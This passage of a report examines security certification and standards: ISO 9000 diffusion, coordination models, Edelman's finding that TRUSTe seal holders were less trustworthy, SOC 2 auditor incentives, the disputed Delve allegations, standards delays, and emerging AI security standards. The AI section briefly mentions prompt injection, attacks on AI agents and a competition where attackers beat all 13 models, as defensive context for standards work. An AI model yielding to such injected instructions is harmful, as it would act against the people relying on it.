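The history of ISO 9000, the international family of quality-management standards, suggests that certification spreads through trade. Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson studied the number of certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002). They found that governments and foreign multinationals did much to drive adoption, and that certification spread between countries with close trading ties. Countries also copied others in a similar position in world trade, which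 looks more like competition than pressure from customers. The results fit the idea that large customers pushed ISO 9000 down their supply chains, but researchers cannot tell from national totals which customers demanded certificates from which suppliers.

### Committees, markets and the cost of a split

Buyers could also settle on a report by negotiating. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares negotiation with leaving the choice to the market, for compatibility standards such as the shape of a plug. In its model, two sides prefer different standards, but each would rather adopt the other's than have no common standard. Two large banks that prefer different security reports for their suppliers are in roughly this position.

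In a committee, the banks talk before either commits to a report. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way, which economists call a war of attrition. This wastes time but does not split the market. In the market version, the banks do not talk, and either can commit irrevocably by writing its preferred report into its contracts. The other bank then follows, unless both commit at once, in which case they are stuck with different reports.

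Invented odds show the difference. Suppose each bank has a one in three chance of committing itself in each round. The chance that exactly one does so is 4/9, and the chance that both do is 1/9. If neither does, they go to another round. This process takes 1.8 rounds on average, but one time in five the banks end up with incompatible demands. In the committee, each bank is more reluctant to act because acting means giving in. If each has a one in five chance of giving way in each round, the process takes about 2.8 rounds on average, but the banks always end up with one report.

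In their model, Farrell and Saloner find that the committee is slower but more likely to achieve coordination. It also does better overall, even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which the two sides negotiate but can still act alone, does better than the committee. The more coordination matters compared with the disagreement, the more the hybrid behaves like a committee.

This result favours formal standards more than critics of slow committees might expect, but it depends on how slow the committee is. Farrell was more concerned about delay in a later paper, *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (1996). He accepts that formal agreement has important advantages over letting the market decide, but describes the delays as severe and shows that a war of attrition can be excessively slow. He suggests starting earlier and changing the voting rules, among other remedies.

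Delay can help to select better proposals, because a company that knows its proposal is good may hold out longer for it. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) weighs this benefit against the time lost. It finds that picking a proposal at random immediately is sometimes better than waiting and sometimes worse. A neutral party who can break deadlocks may improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is best.

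SOC 2 resembles the case in which one side moves first and the rest follow. AICPA controlled both the criteria and the report, so it did not have to wait for an equal partner. SOC 2's success is consistent with Farrell and Saloner, whose market route to a standard works well whenever only one party moves.

The model also leaves out a difference between plugs and security reports. A plug works once everyone uses the same one, but buyers can all accept the same security report and still know little about the seller's security. Their agreement on a report is therefore not evidence of its quality.

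### Who held the trust seals

Online shopping provides a clear test of what a popular certificate proves. From the late 1990s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe for a "trust" seal to display to visitors. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with seals were more trustworthy than those without.

Edelman needed information that visitors did not have, and got it from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It installed the programs it found, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of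 TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. Edelman derives a simple condition for a useful certificate from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

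P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

By his figures, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a rational visitor slightly more suspicious of the site.

The difference remained when Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, to check whether the cause was that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites with more ways to fail the tests. It also remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and type.

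TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of these findings, calling its process rigorous and writing that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because Edelman measured selection, meaning which sites held seals, rather than the effect of getting one. TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified and still have attracted so many bad ones that its members remained worse than average.

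The seal also covered less than visitors probably assumed. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict the software a site offered for download or the number of emails it sent, and Edelman counted both against a site. One member's form produced 485 emails in a week. Such a site could keep its privacy promises and still be one most people would want to avoid.

TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because it earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. According to Edelman, it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that good early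 members gave the seal its reputation and that consumers were slow to notice when worse sites joined.

BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe, probably because it examined applicants more closely. It required each one to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements. The sample included only 287 BBBOnLine sites, so their advantage over uncertified sites is not statistically significant, but BBBOnLine clearly avoided TRUSTe's result. Its closer examination also kept the programme small. It had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates in total, and later closed to new applicants. Buyers who want one certificate for every seller have little use for a strict one that few sellers hold.

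### Insurance claims and breaches

Business certificates may be better evidence of security than web seals, since a company's security team is harder to fool than a shopper. The most encouraging figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The UK government says organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims.

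Part of that difference is probably selection, because a company that volunteers for a security certificate is likely to install its updates already. Insurance also complicates the comparison. Small British organisations can get a basic policy free with the certificate, and a company that never chose its policy may not think to claim on it. The controls should still have some effect, since many common attacks rely on old software or weak passwords. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, but the headline figure is not enough to determine how much of the gap the certificate caused.

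There appears to be no study comparable to Edelman's for SOC 2, and evidence linking ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, to fewer breaches is limited. Simply comparing companies with and without these certificates would not show whether certification reduces breaches. Companies that seek certification tend to hold more of other people's data, which makes them more attractive to attackers. They may also be better at noticing breaches, and so report more even if they suffer fewer. Both effects would make the certificates look less effective than they are, although the care these companies already took before certification would push the comparison in the other direction.

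A more convincing study would follow companies that got a report only because a large customer demanded one, and compare their breaches with those of similar companies that faced no such demand. An even better study would offer free certification to randomly chosen small companies. Without such evidence, buyers have to judge SOC 2 mainly by how its examinations work.

### Who draws the boundary and pays the auditor

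Zeltser sees a structural weakness in SOC 2 because the seller chooses both what the report covers and who audits it. He points out that a company has an incentive to leave out its weakest processes and to choose an observation period that avoids a known problem. The seller also pays the auditor, and an auditor who works quickly and keeps clients happy gets repeat business. TRUSTe had the same incentive to please its clients, although a SOC 2 auditor also risks losing its licence.

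The tools that made SOC 2 cheaper have added to the financial pressure on auditors. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy, which AICPA publishes, warned about "fast and easy" reports and noted that some tool vendors promise a result in weeks or even hours. Some marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said anyone could compare five reports from certain firms and find them identical apart from the client's logo. Another practitioner described intense pressure on fees at medium-sized firms.

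These critics compete with the firms they criticise, and they benefit when audits are slower and more expensive. The tool vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more efficient and accessible, and the accountants partly agree. In Spence's model, a tool that automatically gathers real evidence lowers the cost of SOC 2 for careful and careless companies alike. A tool that fills in evidence for a control the company does not have is dangerous because it removes the extra cost a careless company would otherwise face.

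AICPA's ethics guidance covers the contracts behind these arrangements. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes tool vendors that sell the software and the examination as a package and set the auditor's fee. Other vendors require the auditor to finish by a fixed date or to pay for access to evidence. Some contracts include non-disparagement clauses, which could stop an auditor from telling the client about a problem. An auditor who gets most of its clients from one tool vendor has a strong reason to keep that vendor happy. Under the guidance, auditors should decline the work or withdraw if safeguards cannot reduce a serious threat to their independence.

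In May 2026 AICPA issued new guidance for peer review among accounting firms. According to Journal of Accountancy, AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timetable looks unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, the reviewer may compare several examinations, often about five, from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work did not follow professional standards. The reviewer would then probably classify it as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished examinations. AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews directly from 1 June.

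Five reports should be enough to expose a firm that copies everything, because any two of them would share the same template. They are much less likely to expose an auditor who tests most clients properly and a few laxly. Some signatories are also entirely outside peer review. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explained that people who sign fraudulent reports without a licence, or without enrolling in peer review, are breaking state law. State authorities are then responsible for catching them. Zeltser wrote that he knew of no firm disciplined for lax examinations.

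A seller may suffer for its auditor's mistakes. KPMG, which sells SOC examinations, warns that if an auditor turns out not to be independent, the examined company's report loses credibility. This gives an honest seller a reason to choose a good auditor, but only if buyers are likely to find out about a bad one.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that it says uses AI to help companies get SOC 2 reports quickly. In December 2025 a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed audit reports belonging to hundreds of its customers. The main accusations came the following March, when an anonymous client, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company generated near-identical reports, including their conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

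DeepDelver compared 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and wrote that 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices. This proves little by itself, since companies can reasonably use the same control and describe it in the same words. The alleged test results are more troubling. According to DeepDelver, all 259 leaked Type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. All 259 also stated that there had been no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word each time. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions before the company had described its system.

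DeepDelver also alleged that the software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which customers could adopt with a click. Delve first quoted $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000 when DeepDelver's company mentioned a competitor. The lower price included ISO 27001 and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system.

Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company wrote that it does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions. It said customers can use auditors from its network or choose their own. It described the board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and said that reports naturally overlap when companies adopt a fixed set of controls. In April its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign", according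 to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers had announced moves to rival platforms.

Delve's explanation accounts for the shared descriptions of controls better than for the identical test results at 259 companies. However, the accuser is anonymous and most of the leaked files were drafts. DeepDelver compared some of the drafts with the final versions and reported no differences beyond the auditor's signature, but this does not show what the auditors did before signing. Customers and an investor left, which shows that they lost confidence but does not prove the accusations.

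IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real testing, if the claims about Delve are accurate. In that case, the way the problem came to light would be as worrying as the reports themselves, because customers had been sending the reports to their own buyers to win contracts, and it took a leak and an angry client to start a public argument about them. Edelman found something similar at TRUSTe, where proof of violations came from outside complaints rather than TRUSTe's own checks.

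### The case for a flawed common report

Without a common report, most buyers would go back to questionnaires. In the earlier example, a seller with 40 customers would spend $96,000 a year filling in 40 questionnaires, and none of that money would pay for testing any controls. Most buyers would have to take the seller's word for the answers, because few could afford to send someone to check them. A small buyer might not get an answer at all.

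Even a fairly weak SOC 2 examination adds something to this. The seller's managers have to sign a description of their system, and an outsider looks at some of the evidence. A Type 2 report lists the tests, so a customer can see what the auditor did and complain if it was too little. Preparing for the examination can also lead a company to fix problems it would have ignored when answering a questionnaire. Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible firms and that most of those firms use technology properly. She gives no figures and represents the organisation that owns SOC 2, but the Delve affair does not show that the average report is worthless.

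This defence is persuasive for reports that involve real testing, but not for fabricated ones. A fabricated report can be worse than a questionnaire because the buyer may stop asking questions. A security team that reads a questionnaire knows it is reading the seller's own claims. If the team instead receives a fabricated accountant's opinion and files it unread, it loses even that weak evidence and becomes more confident without good reason.

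Buyers can reduce this risk with little effort. Zeltser advises them to ask which systems and processes the seller left out, and to check whether those included match the service they will use. They can also look up the auditor's licence and peer review results, and check whether the tests seem relevant to the seller's business. A bank that did this for every supplier would lose some of the saving that made a common report attractive, but it would still spend less than on a full review.

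If each buyer has to check auditors, many may leave the work to others, since everyone benefits when someone else catches a bad auditor. Changing certifiers' incentives might work better. Edelman suggested making seal providers liable when they carelessly certify a bad site, or requiring them to publish the complaints they receive. AICPA is considering a milder measure, a "SOC Quality Center" whose participating firms could display a badge of quality, though buyers would then have to decide how far to trust the badge.

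## How long have security standards taken to follow practice in the past?

Formal standards are the main alternative to a report that buyers settle on by themselves, and critics usually complain that they come too late. In five well-known cases before AI, the standard came three to ten years after the practice began, which partly supports this complaint. But much of the delay seems to come before a standards body publishes a draft, so faster committees would probably have saved less time than critics suppose.

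### Where the clock starts and stops

When people disagree about how slow standards are, they are often measuring different things. Typically, someone names a problem, companies release the first tools for it, and practitioners write informal guidance. A standards body then opens a formal project and publishes a draft, then a final text. Assessors then issue the first certificates, and customers may start to demand them. A standards lag can run between any two of these stages, which do not always come in this order.

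ISO 27001, for example, began as a British standard, BS 7799. According to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, a working party from the British government and leading companies started on it in 1992. BSI published the first text, a code of practice called *Information security management*, in 1995. Packt's *ISO 27001's origin* dates ISO's adoption of the code, as ISO 17799, to December 2000. A history by 27kay dates the first edition of ISO 27001, the standard that companies certify against today, to 2005.

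| Event | Date | Time since the working party began |
|---|---|---|
| Working party begins | 1992 | – |
| BSI publishes the code of practice | 15 February 1995 | About 3 years |
| A certification scheme, c:cure, opens | April 1997 | About 5 years |
| ISO adopts the code as ISO 17799 | December 2000 | About 8 years |
| ISO and IEC publish ISO 27001 | 2005 | About 13 years |

The standard took 13 years, or three if the count stops at BSI's code, which was already a formal standard because BSI is Britain's national standards body. The publication date of ISO 17799 also depends on the edition, since the British one, BSI's *Information technology. Code of practice for information security management* (2001), came out the following February.

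British companies could also buy certificates years before the international standard existed. The c:cure scheme opened in 1997, before publication of the part of BS 7799 that set out requirements for a management system, which Packt dates to 1999 and other histories to 1998. A GIAC paper written shortly before ISO adopted the code already lists several certification bodies, including Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas.

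### How ISO makes a standard

ISO and IEC jointly publish the international standards on information security. Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI. Their current procedure comes from a rulebook that took effect on 5 October (ISO/IEC, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Experts explore a subject that may not be ready | Up to 24 months |
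| Proposal | Participating countries vote on starting a project | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Countries comment, and the group revises the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each round of comments |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | They vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

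Suppose a country proposes a standard for protecting backups. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. Those experts write a draft and revise it until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus.

At the enquiry stage, the draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. A "no" without technical comments doesn't count. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the group revises it, and countries usually vote once more on a final text whose technical content can no longer change.

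Voting takes up little of this time. A project has 36 months from its acceptance to reach the approval stage. One round of comments and the enquiry vote take 20 weeks, about an eighth of that time, and most of the rest is available for writing and arguing. ISO has already shortened the votes. In 2005, Quality Digest gave minimum periods of three months for a committee draft and five months for an enquiry draft, or eight months in total.

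The 36-month limit also covers only part of the process. A committee could spend 24 months on preliminary work and 12 weeks on the proposal vote, and then get a 12-month extension to its 36 months. Circulating, approving and publishing the final text could take another 24 weeks. In total, the committee could take more than six and a half years without missing a deadline.

Actual project durations are harder to find. An older ISO planning guide set a default target of three years and an accelerated one of two. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of course notes from Standards Norway, the national standards body, puts the shortest path at nine months. The Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards* gives an average of three years, but the figure is second-hand and matches the default target, so it is only a rough guide. ISO (2026) has replaced the separate tracks with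 the single 36-month limit, which is too recent to have affected any average.

### NIST and the internet's engineers

NIST staff write guides, often with outside experts, publish drafts for comment and decide what to change, without needing a vote among countries. NIST published a draft of SP 800-190, its guide to securing software containers, in April 2017 and the final text that September. SP 800-207, on zero-trust architecture, took about 11 months from its first public draft in September 2019 to the final version. These intervals don't include the time NIST spent writing before it published any draft.

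The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Anyone can submit a draft to one of its working groups, and members debate it by email and at three meetings a year. The chair decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of its active participants. A steering group of about 20 people then reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments before publishing it as a "Proposed Standard".

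In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), the economist Timothy Simcoe used the IETF's public archives of drafts and emails to measure its delays. He followed 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once, counting the days from first submission to final revision. Drafts that became Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days, or a little over two years. More than a third of all the drafts expired without publication, after an average of 487 days.

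| Year of first submission | Average days, Proposed Standards | Average days, other published documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 490 | 221 |
| 1995 | 738 | 426 |
| 1998 | 488 | 652 |
| 2001 | 1,002 | 692 |
| 2003 | 703 | 514 |

Delays for standards roughly doubled between 1993 and 2001, but not steadily, and they were no greater in 1998 than in 1993. Over the whole period, Simcoe's trend line rises by 49 days a year for standards and 31 for other documents.

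### Business interests in the committee room

In the early 1990s about half of the IETF's participants came from companies, and most of the others were academics and government researchers. By 2001 the companies' share was more than 80%, and more companies had products that depended on the outcome of the IETF's work. Microsoft and AOL, for example, each sent proposals to a group working on instant messaging while they were competing for that market.

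Simcoe measured this change with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to businesses. Simply comparing groups with many and few "suits" could mislead, because companies might be drawn to harder technical problems. He therefore used the IETF's other published documents as a comparison. These informational or experimental papers go through the same process, often in the same working group, but do not get the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

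As the business share rose, standards slowed down relative to these documents. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days, so a 30-point increase added nearly eight months. Simcoe's estimate was 5.4 days per point when he compared only documents from the same working group, and 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors turn controversial standards into informational papers. The effect of a 30-point increase therefore ranges from about five months to a year. His published article, *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), also links the slowdown to conflict over the internet's commercial value.

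The effect was largest in the parts of internet technology where innovation was fastest. Relative to the comparison documents, drafts with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer than those from companies. Simcoe attributes this to companies being able to trade favours across several committees, while a professor with one proposal has little to offer.

These results may not fully apply to security assurance. An internet standard can force a company to redesign its product, while a requirement to test backups requires no change to most products. Conflict is more likely when a security standard favours one vendor's method, and the kind of delay that Simcoe found is then reasonable to expect.

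### Five cases from before AI

The table below gives two intervals for each case. The main one runs from an early event in the practice to the best-known standard for it. The other uses a later start or an earlier end that is about as defensible. Both are differences between calendar years, so each could be off by almost a year.

| Practice | Main measurement | Years | Another measurement | Years |
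|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing information security | BS 7799 (1995) to ISO 27001 (2005) | 10 | BS 7799 (1995) to ISO 17799 (2000) | 5 |
| Commercial cloud computing | Amazon rents out servers (2006) to ISO 27017 (2015) | 9 | Cloud Security Alliance's first guidance (2009) to ISO 27017 | 6 |
| Software containers | Docker's release (2013) to SP 800-190 (2017) | 4 | Docker 1.0 (2014) to SP 800-190 | 3 |
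| Zero-trust architecture | Forrester promotes the term (2010) to SP 800-207 (2020) | 10 | Google describes its own system (2014) to SP 800-207 | 6 |
| Payment-card security | Visa's programme (2001) to PCI DSS (2004) | 3 | The same | 3 |
| **Median** | | **9** | | **5** |

Docker runs programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. In a zero-trust system, a company checks every request for access, even one from inside its own network. ISO 27017 covers security controls for cloud services. PCI DSS, the card companies' joint standard, is a private standard by this report's definition, while the other standards here are formal.

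The main measurements range from three to ten years, with a median of nine. With the alternative measurements, the median falls to five. Both medians can come from correct dates, so a claim that security standards lag "by about nine years" means little unless it states which events the lag is measured from and to. Neither median is comparable with the nine years for SOC 2, because that period ran from the publication of a guide until demand became general.

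The five cases include only techniques that eventually got a standard. Leaving out those that never did makes standards look faster. Adding two techniques that still had no standard after ten years would raise the main median from nine years to ten. A proper study would start with a list of new security practices and follow all of them, including those that standards bodies ignored.

For both containers and zero trust, most of the delay came before NIST published a draft. This period made up about four of the four and a half years between Docker's release and SP 800-190, and about nine of the ten years for zero trust. Even an ISO project that used its full 36 months would account for only a third of a nine-year lag. Some of the time before the drafts was probably useful, because NIST could not have written much about securing containers when Docker was first released.

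### What causes delay, and what shortens it

Consensus is slow to reach even when everybody cooperates. Under ISO/IEC's rules, a committee has to respond to every comment, and if two participating countries disagree with the plan for a draft, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. Consensus does not require unanimity, however, and a committee's leaders can overrule an objector after trying in good faith to resolve the objection.

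Much of the work falls to experts who have other jobs. Some who volunteer apparently don't take part, since the rulebook includes a procedure for "persistently inactive" experts. If the expert's national body gives no satisfactory response, ISO or IEC removes the expert, and the national body cannot reappoint them to the same group for a year.

Unsettled techniques also delay standards, because experts can't agree on good practice before anyone knows what works. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the international committee on information security writes that consensus is particularly hard to reach in rapidly changing fields, and gives AI security as an example. The writer, who calls the opinion "somewhat cynical or jaundiced", also worries that committees may publish less mature standards to meet the new deadlines, and that a country that dislikes a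 project could raise side issues until time runs out.

Adopting an existing text can save years. BSI revised BS 7799 and withdrew the 1995 edition in May 1999. ISO adopted the revised code as ISO 17799 in December 2000 through a fast-track procedure. The international procedure therefore took less than two of the nearly six years between the first British text and ISO 17799. BSI had already written most of the text, and companies had tried it in practice.

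In October a single adoption process replaced the fast track. A committee votes for four weeks on whether to consider an outside document, and national bodies then hold the usual 12-week enquiry vote. Publication takes up to six more weeks, so the fixed steps take up to 22 weeks, or about five months. An organisation such as a consortium can also apply for the right to submit its own documents. If the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends or the document goes through the normal procedure. A private standard can therefore become an international one quickly only if enough countries will accept it as written.

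Payment cards were the fastest of the five cases, perhaps for a similar reason. Visa and its competitors already had their own security programmes, so they could combine existing requirements. They also did not need dozens of countries to agree.

Governments can speed up standards writing by setting a deadline. In an executive order of 12 February 2013, President Obama gave NIST one year to produce a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, and NIST published it on 12 February 2014. NIST controlled the final text and drew heavily on existing standards, so a committee of rival companies might not have finished as quickly.

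### The case for waiting

A standard that comes too early can lock in a poor method. Once assessors check for a control and companies have paid for it, both tend to keep it even after experts change their minds. For years, security rules required people to change their passwords regularly. In 2017 NIST advised against this unless there was evidence that someone had stolen the password, partly because people respond to forced changes by choosing weak, predictable passwords. PCI DSS kept requiring a change every 90 days for several more years, so a company that followed NIST's advice could fail its card-security assessment.

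In Simcoe's theoretical model, committee members keep improving their proposals, and each meeting takes time. They should continue as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the delay. They continue too long when members both profit from having their own proposal chosen and cannot easily compensate the losers. The losers then hold out for their own designs even when the best available proposal is already good enough.

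Some of the delay at the IETF may have improved its standards. In earlier work, Simcoe found that standards that took longer were cited more often. But important standards may attract more arguments and more citations, so this does not show that the arguments made them better.

The argument for delaying a standard is strongest where revising it later would be slow or expensive. Suppose a standard published today would prevent $4 million of losses a year, while one published in two years would prevent $6 million (both figures are invented). Over ten years, the early standard prevents $40 million of losses if nobody revises it, and the later one prevents $48 million, so waiting is better. But if the committee publishes now and switches to the better version after three years, the total rises to $54 million, so publishing early is better.

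ISO and IEC also let committees publish documents other than full standards when a subject is still developing. A Technical Specification can contain requirements but needs fewer stages than a full standard. For an urgent need, a committee can publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) if a simple majority approves it in an eight-week vote. Committees may publish competing PASs on the same subject, and each one expires after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

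## How far do formal AI security standards trail the tools?

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. The first finished formal text to cover it came 16 months later, if a NIST list of attacks counts. The first to set requirements took 31 months, and the first from ISO took 49. Attacks on AI agents are newer, and NIST's draft about them was less than a month old in early December 2026. Tools to defend against these attacks usually appeared within months.

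Buyers also need to know that assessors still cannot check a seller against most of these texts.

### What each document contains

| Document | Contents | Status in early December 2026 | Can a company get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI | Final since December 2023 | Yes |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Security requirements for AI systems | Final since April 2025, then turned into EN 304 223 | See EN 304 223 |
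| ETSI EN 304 223 | The same 13 principles, as a European standard | Final since December 2025 | Possible in principle, but the assessment guide was unfinished in January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on attacks against AI | Final since October 2026 | No |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Guidelines on AI and cybersecurity | Preliminary draft | No |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Names and classes of attacks and defences | Final since March 2025, new draft in November 2026 | No |
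| NIST's control overlays | Existing controls adapted to AI | Outline of the first overlay | No |

Of these standards, only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established certification business, which began when ANAB accredited its first certifier nine months after publication. A certified company must have an AI policy, review its AI risks, assess how its AI affects people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. The standard covers much more than security, including data quality and the information users receive. A certifier can check that the vendor of the bank's refund agent planned for hostile emails, but the standard sets no limit on how many may succeed.

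ETSI's text is closer to what a security team wants. ETSI completed the first version, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, 18 days early. SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) counts 72 requirements in it. The European standard followed eight months later, after a three-month approval procedure. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the text to a British government code of practice and earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI therefore started with a text that others had largely written, as ISO did when it adopted BS 7799.

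ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European version, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The difference affects much of what the bank would want to know.

| Matter | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test every system before release and before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Permissions | Give the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs | – |
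| New models | Re-run evaluations on any released model they plan to use | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Records | Log what the system and its users do | Study the logs for unexpected behaviour, and log changes to system prompts |
| Suppliers | Assess an outside provider before working with it | Ensure that the provider follows the standard |

A vendor could meet every requirement in the testing row by testing its own agent, which gives the bank evidence but no assurance. The recommendation about suppliers could matter more over time, because companies that follow it will ask their own providers to meet the standard, much as companies with SOC 2 reports sometimes ask their suppliers for one.

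The ETSI standard names prompt injection only in its introduction. The relevant requirement is that developers and operators design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it doesn't specify how well. Attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the public competition described earlier, so every vendor could pass or fail depending on how strict the assessor is. To address this, ETSI is writing a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against the standard. techUK described it as still in development in January 2026.

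ISO/IEC 27090 gives more detail on the attacks themselves. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers at least a dozen, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and limit it. The standard is guidance, so a company can't pass or fail it. An assessor could still use it to decide what to look for in an ISO 42001 audit.

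| Stage of ISO/IEC 27090 | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 2022 | – |
| Comments on the committee draft close | 21 March 2024 | 15 to 27 months |
| BSI publishes the draft for public comment | 16 April 2025 | 13 months |
| The final draft reaches the approval stage | 12 March 2026 | 11 months |
| ISO and IEC publish the standard | 14 October 2026 | 7 months |

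Even if the work began on the last day of 2022, the text took more than 38 months to reach approval. ISO's new limit for that part of the process is 36 months, although this is counted from when countries accept a project, which may have been later. The last stage, a final vote and publication, is the hardest to defend. ISO/IEC (2026) came out 31 weeks after its final draft in March, while the current rules allow about 12 weeks. Countries can't change the technical content at that stage, so the advice was at least seven months old when it was published.

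Before the standard was published, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* cited the project as an example of ISO's slow and tedious processes. The scope also changed, from "security threats and failures" in ISO/IEC's description of the 2024 draft to "threats and compromises" in the published version. ISO27001security notes that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards design flaws, accidents and insiders.

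NIST's Cyber AI Profile is at a much earlier stage. It organises AI advice under the headings of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use, and covers both protecting AI systems and using AI to defend other systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was released as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments open until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an "initial public draft" in 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which US agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

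The taxonomy is the most finished of NIST's texts and the least demanding, since it contains no requirements to comply with. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when in a system's life they happen. NIST finished one edition in January 2024, which described prompt injection, and another in March 2025. NIST (2026) released a new draft on 9 November that concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is meant to inform "other standards and future practice guides", according to its abstract. Other documents already depend on the taxonomy, most clearly NIST's control overlays.

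### How an overlay changes a control

NIST's overlays adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls for ordinary computer systems, to different kinds of AI. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. Its two examples are AI that scans résumés to predict which job applicants will succeed and AI that predicts when machines will need repair.

NIST matches each attack in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. It assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for systems of "moderate" impact, so it sets those aside and adapts the rest to the example. In practice, it also keeps some controls from that set where AI changes what they involve.

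"Least privilege" (AC-06) is one of these. In the catalogue, it means giving people and programs only the access they need for their work. The outline adapts it as follows.

| Part of the entry | What NIST wrote for predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Already in the moderate set? | Yes |
| When it applies | Continuously |
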